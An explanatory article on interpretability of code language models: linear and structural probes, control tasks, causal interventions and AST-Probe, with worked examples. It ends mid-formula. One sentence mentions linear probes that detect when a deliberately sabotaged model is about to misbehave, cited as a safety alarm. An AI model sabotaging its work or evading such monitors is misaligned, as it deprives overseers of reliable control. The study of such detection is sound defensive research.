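# Do Code Models Use the Syntax That Linear Probes Recover? Syntax Trees, Causal Tests and the Localization of Hallucinated Code

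## What it means for a model to encode syntax and to use it

Code language models are neural networks trained on large collections of source code. Some write programs from a description in English, and others classify finished programs, for instance as correct or faulty. Every program has a grammatical structure, which a compiler or interpreter represents as a tree. Researchers can rebuild much of this tree from the numbers a code model computes internally, often with only a linear map. But a network can carry information that no later step of its computation uses, so the models may use syntax, but this finding alone does not establish that they do.

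### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, such as words, pieces of words, operators and brackets. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a *hidden state*. In BERT, a widely studied language model for English, each hidden state has 768 numbers.

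Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer does two things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write them (leaving out a rescaling step) as

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ stands for the hidden states after layer l. Only the attention step, Attn, moves information between token positions. The MLP step, a small network inside the layer, transforms each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing hidden states, so information added by an early layer can persist through the last layer even if no later layer uses it. After the last layer, a linear map turns the hidden state into scores, one for each possible next token in a model that generates code, or one for each label in a model that classifies it.

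### A line of Python and its tree

Consider the line `total = price + tax * 2`. A parser turns it into an *abstract syntax tree* (AST), whose labelled nodes stand for statements and expressions:

```
Assign
├── Name: total
└── BinOp: +
    ├── Name: price
    └── BinOp: *
        ├── Name: tax
        └── Constant: 2
```

The labels are Python's own. The *ast* page of the Python documentation lists BinOp, an operation with two operands, as one class of expression, and describes a helper function, parse(), that produces such trees from source code. The multiplication sits deeper than the addition because Python multiplies first, although nothing in the text of the line marks this order. If a programmer writes `(price + tax) * 2` instead, the two operators trade places in the tree, and the brackets get no node of their own. The tree is "abstract" in the sense that it keeps the structure but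 drops the punctuation that produced it.

### Probes, and what "decodable" means

Researchers usually test whether a hidden state encodes any of this structure by using a *probe*, a small model that predicts a property from another model's hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. Researchers run a trained model f on many inputs and save the hidden states at some layer. They label each hidden state with the property, such as the token's depth in the tree. Then they train a second model g to predict the label from the hidden state, without changing f. A *linear* probe computes only Wh + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h plus a constant, sometimes followed by a fixed function that turns the result into probabilities.

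A probe's accuracy means little by itself. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8. Whether that is high depends on what a constant guess would score and on what the same probe scores on a version of f with random weights, which can be surprisingly high. A property is *decodable* when a probe predicts it from hidden states better than fair baselines like these.

Researchers train the model f once, for its own task, and then train the probe g on f's hidden states for a different task. Belinkov's central criticism is that g's score no longer involves f's original task. The score therefore shows a correlation between hidden states and a property, but leaves open whether the property affects what f predicts. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), for example, takes two read-outs from a single run of a language model. One is a linear probe on a hidden state, and the other is the model's own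 final layer, which produces the Yes or No that a user sees. The two share no computation after they branch off, so removing the probe does not change the answer at all.

It is reasonable to think that a linear probe is too simple to invent the property it finds, but this doesn't show that later layers use the same information. Some early work concluded that whatever a linear probe finds must be a feature the network uses, an argument Belinkov traces to a 2018 paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema. Belinkov also cites work by Lovering and colleagues (2021) in which models' predictions were more consistent with a property when it was easier to extract. A good probe score can therefore be a useful hint about where to look for features the network uses.

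A model *uses* encoded information when changing that information in its hidden states changes its output in the expected way. The output must change as expected because almost any damage to a hidden state can change it.

### Three cases with two numbers

Suppose that a hidden state has just two numbers, h = (h₁, h₂), and that the model computes a score from them to predict whether `return` comes next. A positive score predicts `return`, a negative score predicts something else, and zero favors neither. Python allows `return` only inside a function, so whether it is legal depends on the syntax tree. In all three cases below, h₁ is 1 inside a function and −1 outside, and the probe reads h₁. The table shows each case for a token inside a function.

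| Case | Hidden state | Model's score | Score after setting h₁ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and model read the same number | (1, 0.4) | 2h₁ = 2 | 0 |
| Model ignores the probed number | (1, 0.4) | 5h₂ = 2 | 2 |
| Both numbers hold the property, model reads the other one | (1, 1) | 2h₂ = 2 | 2 |

The probe reports "inside a function" every time, correctly and with the same confidence. Nothing in its accuracy distinguishes the rows.

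When the probe and the model read the same number, h₁, changing it shows that the model uses it. Deleting h₁ removes the model's preference for `return`. Setting h₁ to −1 changes the score to −2, so the model rejects `return`, as it should for a token outside a function.

In the middle row, h₂ holds something else, such as how strongly the preceding token alone suggests `return`, and the model bases its output on that. Deleting h₁ ruins the probe but leaves the output unchanged, because the model encodes the syntax but does not use it. This also happens in real networks. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these models still distinguished past from present tense with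 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a model whose training data mixed the tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors that the models started from. In a model of the same type trained on the full data, starting from random word vectors instead lowered tense accuracy from about 84% to 60%.

A more familiar example is counting letters in a word, which language models are notoriously bad at. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that the correct count can still be decoded from earlier layers when the model outputs a wrong one, so the information is present but does not reach the answer.

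In the bottom row, the model relies on syntax, but deleting the probed number doesn't change the output because the model uses a second copy. The output alone therefore can't distinguish this case from the row above. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, describe this possibility with a hidden state made of two identical copies, and they found signs of such *redundant encoding* in BERT. Their formal test for use is whether the output has a non-zero gradient with respect to the part of the hidden state that holds the syntax, meaning that a small change there changes the output. In the bottom row, the gradient is 0 for h₁ and 2 for h₂, so the result depends on which copy one tests.

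Training a new probe after the deletion can distinguish the two lower rows. The new probe succeeds if there are two copies, because it can read h₂, and fails if there is only one. This assumes that the habit of wording carries no information about functions, but in real code it probably would.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare redundancy to an OR gate. If either of two components is enough to produce an output, disabling only one of them has no effect. In real networks, though, when researchers disable a component and a backup takes over, the backup tends to make up only part of the loss, roughly 70% in one study they cite, so some effect usually remains visible.

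A change of the expected kind in the output therefore supports the claim that the model uses a property, while an unchanged output is only weak evidence that it doesn't. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reason that a model cannot be using information if a probe for it does no better than chance. Barez and colleagues warn against inferring from low accuracy that the information is absent, because the probe may be too weak. Their caution seems right for linear probes in particular, because the layers above a hidden state are not linear and could use a property stored in a form that no weighted sum reveals.

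In a large network, one accurate probe can draw on both information the model uses and information it largely does not use. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) showed this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, though their probe concerned truth rather than syntax. It predicted whether a statement was true from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. They split the hidden states into many separate features and disabled groups of equal size. Disabling features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. Disabling the probe-only features mainly affected the probe's output.

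### Ways to intervene

An *intervention* is a change made to hidden states or attention during a run to see how it affects the output. Four kinds are common in this field.

*Erasure* removes a property so that a probe can no longer read it. For a linear probe with weight vector w, the basic step is

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which subtracts the part of h that lies along w. With w = (1, 0) it turns (1, 0.4) into (0, 0.4), the deletion in the table. The choice of probe matters when there are two copies. A probe with w = (1, 0) leaves the second copy in place, whereas one that weights both numbers equally, w = (1, 1), turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), and the model's score drops to zero after all.

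*Counterfactual editing* replaces the property. Tucker and colleagues adjust a hidden state in small steps until the probe decodes a different parse of the same sentence, then run the rest of the model on the edited state.

*Activation patching* copies hidden states or other internal values from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of saving values from a run on "The Louvre is in", writing them over the corresponding values in a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checking how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.

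*Attention masking* stops chosen tokens from taking information from others. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used it to trace how factual information moves through two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. In the middle-to-upper layers, blocking the last token's attention to the subject of the sentence lowered the probability of the model's prediction by up to 60%.

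### Hallucinated code, and who is being asked

One practical use of recovered syntax is to find mistakes in code that a model wrote. *Code hallucination* here means generated code that looks plausible but fails the stated requirement or cannot run as intended, which is close to the definition in *CodeHalu* (2024). *CodeTD* (2026) applies the term to any code that does not solve the given problem. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reserves it for code that refers to something nonexistent or impossible, such as an import of the invented module torchtext.secure_tokenizers, and treats an off-by-one loop bound as an ordinary error. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists the distinction between hallucinations and mistakes as an open problem in the field.

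The broad definition includes many faults that leave the syntax intact. *CodeTD* attributes about 78% of incorrect code from current models to logical errors, where the program does the wrong thing. Such code typically parses. If the task called for `tax * 3` and the model wrote `tax * 2`, the line's syntax tree has the right shape but one wrong constant at a leaf. A parser cannot find this fault, and it is not obvious that a tree rebuilt from hidden states would do better.

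*Localization* means ranking or marking the lines of a program that contain the fault. It can involve up to three models, which are easy to confuse. The *generator* is the language model that wrote the code. The *detector* predicts whether code contains a hallucination. The probe reads hidden states from either the generator or the detector. In *CoHalLo* (Jia, Sang and colleagues, 2025), for example, six language models wrote the programs, a separate classifier judged them, and the probe read only the classifier's hidden states.

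Researchers can ask why a generator wrote a faulty line, including whether it failed to track the program's structure at that point, or which features of the finished code led a detector to call it faulty. An answer to one question does not carry over to the other, because a separate detector played no part in writing the line. The detector may also see the whole program at once, while a generator that writes from left to right has only the text so far.

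The claim that a localization method finds faulty lines also needs different evidence from the claim that it explains the detector's decision. People can check the first by marking the faults by hand and comparing them with the method's output, but testing the second requires intervening on the detector. A ranking can be accurate without explaining the decision. If most faults in a dataset were in loop conditions, a rule that always ranked loop conditions first would score well without using a detector at all. Conversely, if a detector had learned to flag programs because of an irrelevant commenting habit, a faithful explanation would point to a comment, which could be several lines away from the fault.

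Detecting faults is useful in its own right. Barez and colleagues make this point about linear probes that detect when a deliberately sabotaged model is about to misbehave. The probes separate the two conditions almost perfectly, which may be enough for a safety alarm, whatever the mechanism. Jia and colleagues, however, present their system as uncovering the syntactic information "driving the model's hallucination judgments". That is a claim about what determines the detector's decision, whereas the localization scores they report measure how well the system ranks lines.

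## The structural probe and what its accuracy shows

Most probes predict a single label for each token, such as its part of speech. A syntax tree is harder to predict because it relates all the words of a sentence to one another. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, showed how to read such a tree from hidden states with one matrix. They worked on English, as did most of the researchers who have since argued about what a probe's accuracy means. AST-Probe later adapted the structural probe to code.

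Hewitt and Manning used *dependency trees*, in which every node is a word and each edge links a word to the word that governs it, such as a subject to its verb. An abstract syntax tree also has nodes, such as BinOp, that match no single token. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a plain-language account of the method, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The tree links "chef" directly to "was", but "store", which comes right before "was" in the sentence, is four edges away from it.

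Counting edges in this way gives a *tree distance* for every pair of words. These distances determine the whole tree except the direction of its edges, because two words are neighbors exactly when their distance is 1. If the distances between a sentence's hidden states equaled its tree distances, the geometry of the hidden states would encode the tree. We can't expect this of complete hidden states, which also encode meaning, word order and much else. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for a linear map that makes the distances between hidden states approximately match the tree distances.

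### How the probe builds a tree

The probe is a matrix B. Multiplying a hidden state h by B gives a new vector Bh, usually a shorter one. The probe's estimate of the tree distance between words i and j is the squared distance between their new vectors:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

To find B, Hewitt and Manning used newspaper sentences that people had already parsed. They adjusted B in small steps to minimize the total error

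Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(wᵢ, wⱼ) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where d is the true tree distance and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. A sentence has |s|² word pairs, so the fraction turns each sentence's total error into an average.

For a new sentence, they estimate the distance between every pair of words and take the *minimum spanning tree*, the tree that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One can build it by going through the pairs from closest to farthest and drawing an edge between each pair unless it would close a loop. The score, called the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), is the percentage of edges in the true tree that also appear in the predicted one, ignoring their direction.

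### A four-word example

In the sentence "Dogs chase small cats", "chase" governs "dogs" and "cats", and "cats" governs "small". The tree therefore has three edges: dogs–chase, chase–cats and small–cats. Suppose that each hidden state has three numbers:

| Word | Hidden state h | Bh |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| chase | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| small | (−1, 1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| cats | (0, 1, 4) | (0, 1) |

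The third number is the word's position in the sentence. B has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so it drops this number and keeps the other two. The distances are then:

| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance without B | Squared distance with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs–chase | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| chase–cats | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| small–cats | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| dogs–cats | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| chase–small | 2 | 3 | 2 |
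| dogs–small | 3 | 9 | 5 |

With B, the three closest pairs are the three true edges, so the predicted tree is correct and the UUAS is 100. Without B, the closest pairs are dogs–chase, chase–small and small–cats, which chain the words in their written order. This chain uses no syntax, but it contains two of the three true edges, for a UUAS of 67.

Even with B, one estimate is wrong, at 5 instead of 3 for "dogs" and "small". The edges dogs–chase and small–cats both run along the first axis, so together they add 2² = 4 to the squared distance instead of 1 + 1 = 2. With a third axis, each edge could have its own axis. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between any two words would then equal the number of edges between them, and the same construction works for any tree if there are enough axes. Unsquared distances can't match every tree, because a word with three neighbors would have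 to lie halfway between each pair of them, which is impossible. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better and left the reason open, but this geometry is probably part of it.

A second matrix B is fitted so that ‖Bh‖² matches a word's depth in the tree. These depths supply the missing edge directions, because the deeper of two words joined by an edge depends on the other.

### Results on English

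Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo, an older model with recurrent layers. On newspaper sentences held out from the probe's training, the best layer of BERT-large scored 82.5 and ELMo's first layer scored 77.0. A baseline that links each word to the next scored 48.9. The strongest baseline, a version of ELMo's first layer with random weights, scored 59.8.

Each hidden state in BERT-large has 1,024 numbers, but the probe's trees stopped improving once Bh had 64 or 128. The probe recovers the tree from a small part of the hidden-state space, called the *syntactic subspace*. In the four-word example, this subspace is the plane of the first two numbers.

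The probe can therefore decode syntax trees from both models. It is less clear how much of its success comes from the hidden states and how much from the probe's own training.

### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained model, so it might learn the grammar from the parsed sentences and need little from the hidden states beyond the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. No language model can have learned such tags from English text. A probe can get them right only by memorizing which word has which tag. They defined

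selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and a small neural network 97.3%. On the control task, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the neural network 92.8%, which gives selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5. The network's 0.1-point advantage on real tags may well come from its greater capacity to memorize.

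Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, and barely more accurate than on the random-weight version (96.3%). But its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0) or the random-weight version (20.6). This suggests that on the second layer the probe relied less on recognizing individual words and more on something that training had produced.

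The results for syntax trees are less reassuring. The real task was to find the word that governs each word. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly chose, once for each word in the vocabulary, whether it would always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the most similar to the structural probe of those they tested, scored 89.0% on real syntax and 82.4% on the control task, a selectivity of only 6.6. A small neural network did slightly better on the control task (93.0%) than on real syntax (92.3%).

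Researchers still use control tasks. Barez and colleagues present them as a check on high probe accuracy, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to a different shortcut. The probes in that work predict whether patching a hidden state into another run will succeed. A probe could partly predict this from the state's position in the chain of reasoning, so the control labels depend on position instead of on the word. A control task only tests for the shortcut its designers had in mind, so one designed to detect word memorization does not test whether a probe recovers a syntax tree by linking adjacent words.

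### Why a strong enough probe always finds the tree

Hewitt and Liang remarked that if hidden states preserve the text, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this into a proof and drew a more radical conclusion. They measure how much the hidden states R reveal about a syntactic property T by their mutual information,

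I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The proof compares R with the sentence S in two steps:

1. The model computes R from S alone, so R cannot contain more information about T than S does: I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R).
2. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, one can in principle work out S from R. R then cannot contain less information than S either: I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).

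The two amounts must therefore be equal. The assumption in the second step is mild. There are vastly more possible vectors than sentences, so two different sentences are extremely unlikely to have exactly the same vector.

A strong enough probe could first identify the text from the hidden states and then parse it. It would find the right tree even if the language model had random weights, because the proof does not depend on training. For source code, the second step needs only an ordinary parser, which assigns exactly one tree to any valid program. A program's syntax tree can therefore always be recovered from hidden states that preserve its text. In a model that processes text from left to right, however, a single token's hidden state can reveal only what the text up to that token determines.

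Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no real difference between a probe that extracts syntax and one that learns the task. Any probe's error gives a lower limit on the information in the hidden states, so they recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. They also object to choosing probes for high selectivity. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so this criterion favors probes that memorize badly, even though knowing a language involves memorizing many words.

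As their own baseline, they used *control functions*, which replace each hidden state with a poorer version of itself. One control function used the word's fastText vector, which is the same in every sentence. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later argued that control functions and control tasks are equivalent as long as the control is random.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText in eleven languages. In labeling the relation between a word and its governor, BERT provided at most 12% more information than fastText, in English, and less than 5% more in five of the other languages. For part-of-speech tags, BERT provided more information in only five of the eleven languages. Its estimated advantage in the other six was slightly negative, which is impossible in theory, so real probes with limited training data evidently fall well short of the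 perfect probe in the proof.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and they encourage researchers to study ease of extraction, although they propose no measure of it. The structural probe's results seem best understood in terms of ease of extraction. According to the proof, ELMo and its random-weight version contain the same information about trees, yet the same simple probe scored 77.0 on ELMo and 59.8 on the random-weight version. The gap must come from how accessible the information is, so training evidently put much of the tree into a form that a linear map can read. Later layers also apply linear maps to hidden states, so they could read the tree too, but they don't necessarily do so.

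### Nonsense words

Even a simple probe may rely on something other than syntax. In "Dogs chase small cats", a reader who knew no grammar could guess from the meanings of the words that the dogs do the chasing. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested for this by taking ordinary English sentences with known trees and replacing many of the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words that had suitable endings, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". The trees stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should have done equally well on both versions.

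They trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences, using hidden states from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. All the probes did worse on the nonsense versions. The kind they trained like a conventional parser lost 15.4 points of UUAS on average. On BERT, it still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline given only each word's position and context-free vector.

The structural probe's score was the correlation between its predicted distances and the true ones. BERT's lead over a baseline that always guesses the most common tree for the sentence's length fell from 0.078 to 0.037. With GPT-2, the probe scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 achieved by linking each word to the next.

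Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about the language models, because the probes may explain the result. The probes were trained only on real words and may have learned to use meaning because it was available. Most of the invented words were presumably absent from the language models' training data too, so the models' hidden states may also have been worse than usual.

Another problem is that trees without labels or directions are easy to predict. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 labels of a standard annotation scheme raises the number to over a billion. The nonsense-word test would be easy to repeat in code, since consistently renaming a program's variables doesn't change the shape of its tree.

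### Long links and deep structures

An average score also does not show which edges a probe finds. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on ordinary English, then tested them on 80,000 artificial sentences whose structure they controlled. They probed the hidden states of BERT-large and the larger Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They used both the original probe and an extension that also predicts each edge's direction and type.

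The probes strongly favored links between nearby words. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", the adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun that could be mistaken for the subject. A three-word separation lowered accuracy on the subject–verb edge by about 40 percentage points. A single prepositional phrase also caused errors. In a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tends to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys", and it got most such sentences wrong.

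Accuracy also fell with depth. For edges about ten levels down in ordinary sentences, the probes did no better than distances between hidden states computed without the matrix B. But how far apart two words are in the sentence seems to matter more than depth. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are adjacent. The probes found inner edges like this one more often than the outer edges, whose words are farther apart.

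Despite these weaknesses, the probes were far more accurate overall than a baseline that estimates tree distance from word order, and in most conditions they also beat the plain distances between hidden states. They must therefore capture more than adjacency.

A word's predictability from context made little difference to the probes' accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this to suggest that the probes would cope better with nonsensical sentences than with long or deeply nested ones. This seems to conflict with the results on invented words. The results may differ because an unexpected real word still has a familiar part of speech and familiar associations with other words, whereas an invented word provides few clues beyond its ending.

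The preference for nearby words could have several causes. Most edges in the training sentences join adjacent words, which would teach the probe to expect short edges. The models may store syntax in a form that no linear map can recover well, or they may not represent difficult structures accurately. The experiments do not separate these explanations, and only the last would be a failure of the model. The cause matters for code, where deep nesting and long links are common. For example, the last statement of a loop can be dozens of lines from the line that opens it.

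### Do models with better trees have better grammar?

If language models rely on the trees that probes recover, one might expect models with more accurate trees to make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 openly available models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one process text from left to right, like GPT-2 and Llama. Seven, including two versions of RoBERTa, read the whole sentence at once, and four are T5 models, which combine the two designs.

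BLiMP, the benchmark used to measure grammar, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is acceptable. For instance, "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" is acceptable, but the same sentence with "aggravates" is not. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence.

To measure the trees, Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntax probes for each model:

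- the structural probe, with 256 numbers in Bh;
- an *orthogonal* probe, which replaces B with a rotation followed by a rescaling of each axis;
- a *head-word* probe, which predicts the governor of each word, so that its score also depends on the direction of the edges.

They subtracted each word's initial, context-free vector from its hidden state to reduce the influence of word meaning. For the structural and head-word probes, they then picked the layer that gave the most accurate trees on newspaper text. The orthogonal probe used the structural probe's layer.

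A model with better hidden states overall might score well on both trees and grammar, even if the two were otherwise unrelated. The researchers therefore added a control probe with a task unrelated to syntax. It predicts how far apart two words with the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context.

For each probe they then fitted a straight line across the 32 models:

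BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, on the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

A slope of 0.133 means a model with 10 more points of tree accuracy tends to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. With a p-value of 0.117, even this small effect could be due to chance. The structural probe's score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores between models, and the control probe on the same layers accounts for nearly as much. When the regression includes both probes, the structural probe's slope falls to 0.109 (p = 0.214). The only statistically significant result in the table is for a control probe,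 and its effect is tiny.

Agarwal and colleagues also ran the regression separately for each of 13 grammatical phenomena. The structural and orthogonal probes significantly predicted accuracy on just one, the agreement of words like "themselves" with the nouns they refer to. That result may be a coincidence, because the control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which it has no obvious connection to. For agreement between subjects and verbs, where syntax should matter a lot, the slope for the structural probe was slightly negative and far from significant.

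They then looked at individual sentences in four of the hardest sets, defining a *critical edge* that should help decide the pair, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate". If the model used the tree, it should tend to get the pair right when the probe finds this edge and wrong when the probe misses it. In three of the four sets, whether the probe found the edge matched whether the model got the pair right in only 40 to 60% of pairs for most models. A broader test compared the trees for pairs a model got right with those for pairs it got wrong. The trees for correct pairs were significantly more accurate for at least five models in only 8 of the 67 sets.

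The 40 to 60% match rate is hard to interpret without the two success rates, even though it looks like chance. If a probe finds the edge in 90% of sentences and the model gets 50% of the pairs right, the outcomes must match in 40 to 60% of cases, no matter how closely they are related. A match rate in this range is strong evidence against a connection only when the two success rates are similar.

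The regression also does not rule out a relationship. The slope and p-value for the structural probe imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.30, so the true effect could be about twice the estimate. Many of the 32 models belong to the same few families, so they provide less evidence than 32 independent models would.

A more basic limitation is that comparing models does not test whether any of them uses its tree, as intervening on one would. If all 32 models relied on their trees but made most of their BLiMP mistakes because of unfamiliar words, tree accuracy would hardly predict BLiMP accuracy, even though changing the tree inside any of the models would change its answers. Conversely, if larger models had both better trees and better grammar, the two scores would rise together even if no model used its tree.

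Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they made no interventions, but argue that without a correlation there is no causal link to investigate. However, a missing correlation doesn't rule out a causal link, and edits made through structural probes do change the output of some models. Their study is good evidence that a probe's score poorly predicts how well a model handles grammar, but it does not show that models fail to use the syntax they encode.

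The wider literature shows a similar mismatch. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, with little difference between grammatical phenomena. The models' behavior varies much more across phenomena, with median accuracy on BLiMP above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for quantifiers such as "every" and for the rules on what a pronoun can refer to.

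Graichen and colleagues take this as further evidence that successful probing alone does not reliably show whether a model uses syntax. They also warn that the 85% may be inflated, because researchers are more likely to publish positive results. Only 19% of the studies in the review used interventions.

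## AST-Probe: recovering whole syntax trees from code models

The structural probe recovers only unlabeled links between words, but a program's syntax tree also has labeled nodes that match no single token. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) predicts the whole tree, including its labels, from a code model's hidden states. It first rewrites the tree as three vectors, which a simple probe can predict entry by entry.

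### From a tree to three vectors

Their running example contains these two lines of Python:

```
selected = element
break
```

The parser they use, tree-sitter, keeps every token as a leaf, even the equals sign, which Python's own parser drops:

```
block
├── expression_statement
│   └── assignment
│       ├── selected
│       ├── =
│       └── element
└── break_statement
    └── break
```

The first step makes the tree binary, so that every inner node has exactly two children. It follows three rules, adapted from a 2018 method for parsing English:

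- If a node's only child is another inner node, the two merge. Here expression_statement and assignment become one node.
- If a node has more than two children, an extra node labeled ∅ groups some of them. Here it groups `=` and `element`.
- If a chain of nodes ends in a single token, the chain disappears and the token takes over its label. Here `break` takes over the label break_statement.

```
block (height 3)
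├── expression_statement-assignment (height 2)
│   ├── selected
│   └── ∅ (height 1)
│       ├── =
│       └── element
└── break [break_statement]
```

The second step looks at each pair of neighboring tokens and finds their *lowest common ancestor*, the lowest node that contains both. The vector d lists the heights of these nodes, and c lists their labels:

| Neighboring tokens | d | c |
|---|---|---|
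| `selected`, `=` | 2 | expression_statement-assignment |
| `=`, `element` | 1 | ∅ |
| `element`, `break` | 3 | block |

The third vector, u, has one entry per token: the label that the token took over, or ∅ if it took over none. Here u = (∅, ∅, ∅, break_statement).

To rebuild the tree, one splits the tokens at the largest value in d, labels the new node with the matching entry of c, and repeats this on each side:

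1. The largest value in (2, 1, 3) is 3, between `element` and `break`. The top node is therefore a block, with `selected = element` on its left and `break` on its right.
2. The values (2, 1) remain on the left. The larger one separates `selected` from `= element`, under expression_statement-assignment.
3. The last value separates `=` from `element`, under ∅.

Deleting ∅, separating the merged labels and putting break_statement back above `break` then gives the original tree.

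Only the order of the values matters, so (4, 1, 9) would produce the same tree. A mistake in the order can move whole branches. With (1, 2, 3), the assignment would contain only `selected =`, and `element` would attach directly to the block.

### Predicting the vectors from hidden states

Like the structural probe, AST-Probe multiplies each hidden state h by a matrix B, but it requires the rows of B to be perpendicular and have length 1. This makes Bh an *orthogonal projection*, which keeps the part of h inside the syntactic subspace and discards the rest. The structural probe doesn't have this constraint, so it can also stretch some directions and shrink others.

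Write sᵢ for the projected vector Bhᵢ of token i. The probe predicts the three vectors as follows:

- For d, it computes the squared distance ‖sᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ‖² between neighboring tokens.
- For c, it learns one vector for each label and picks the label whose vector has the largest dot product with the difference sᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ.
- For u, it does the same with a second set of label vectors and with sᵢ itself.

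Suppose the subspace has only two dimensions and the projected vectors are (0, 1) for `selected`, (2, 1) for `=`, (2, 2) for `element` and (2, −1) for `break`. Suppose also the label vectors for c are (−1, 0) for the assignment, (0, −1) for ∅ and (0, 1) for the block.

| Neighboring tokens | Difference | Squared distance | Dot product: assignment | Dot product: ∅ | Dot product: block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
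| `selected`, `=` | (−2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| `=`, `element` | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| `element`, `break` | (0, 3) | 9 | 0 | −3 | 3 |

The squared distances have the same order as (2, 1, 3), and the largest dot product in each row corresponds to the correct label. For u, the label vectors (0, 1) for ∅ and (0, −1) for break_statement would also give the correct labels, because only `break` has a negative second number.

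Training adjusts B and the label vectors together to minimize

L = L_d + L_c + L_u + λ‖BBᵀ − I‖²

The first term compares every pair of entries in d:

L_d = Σᵢ﹤ⱼ max(0, 1 − sign(dᵢ − dⱼ)(d̂ᵢ − d̂ⱼ))

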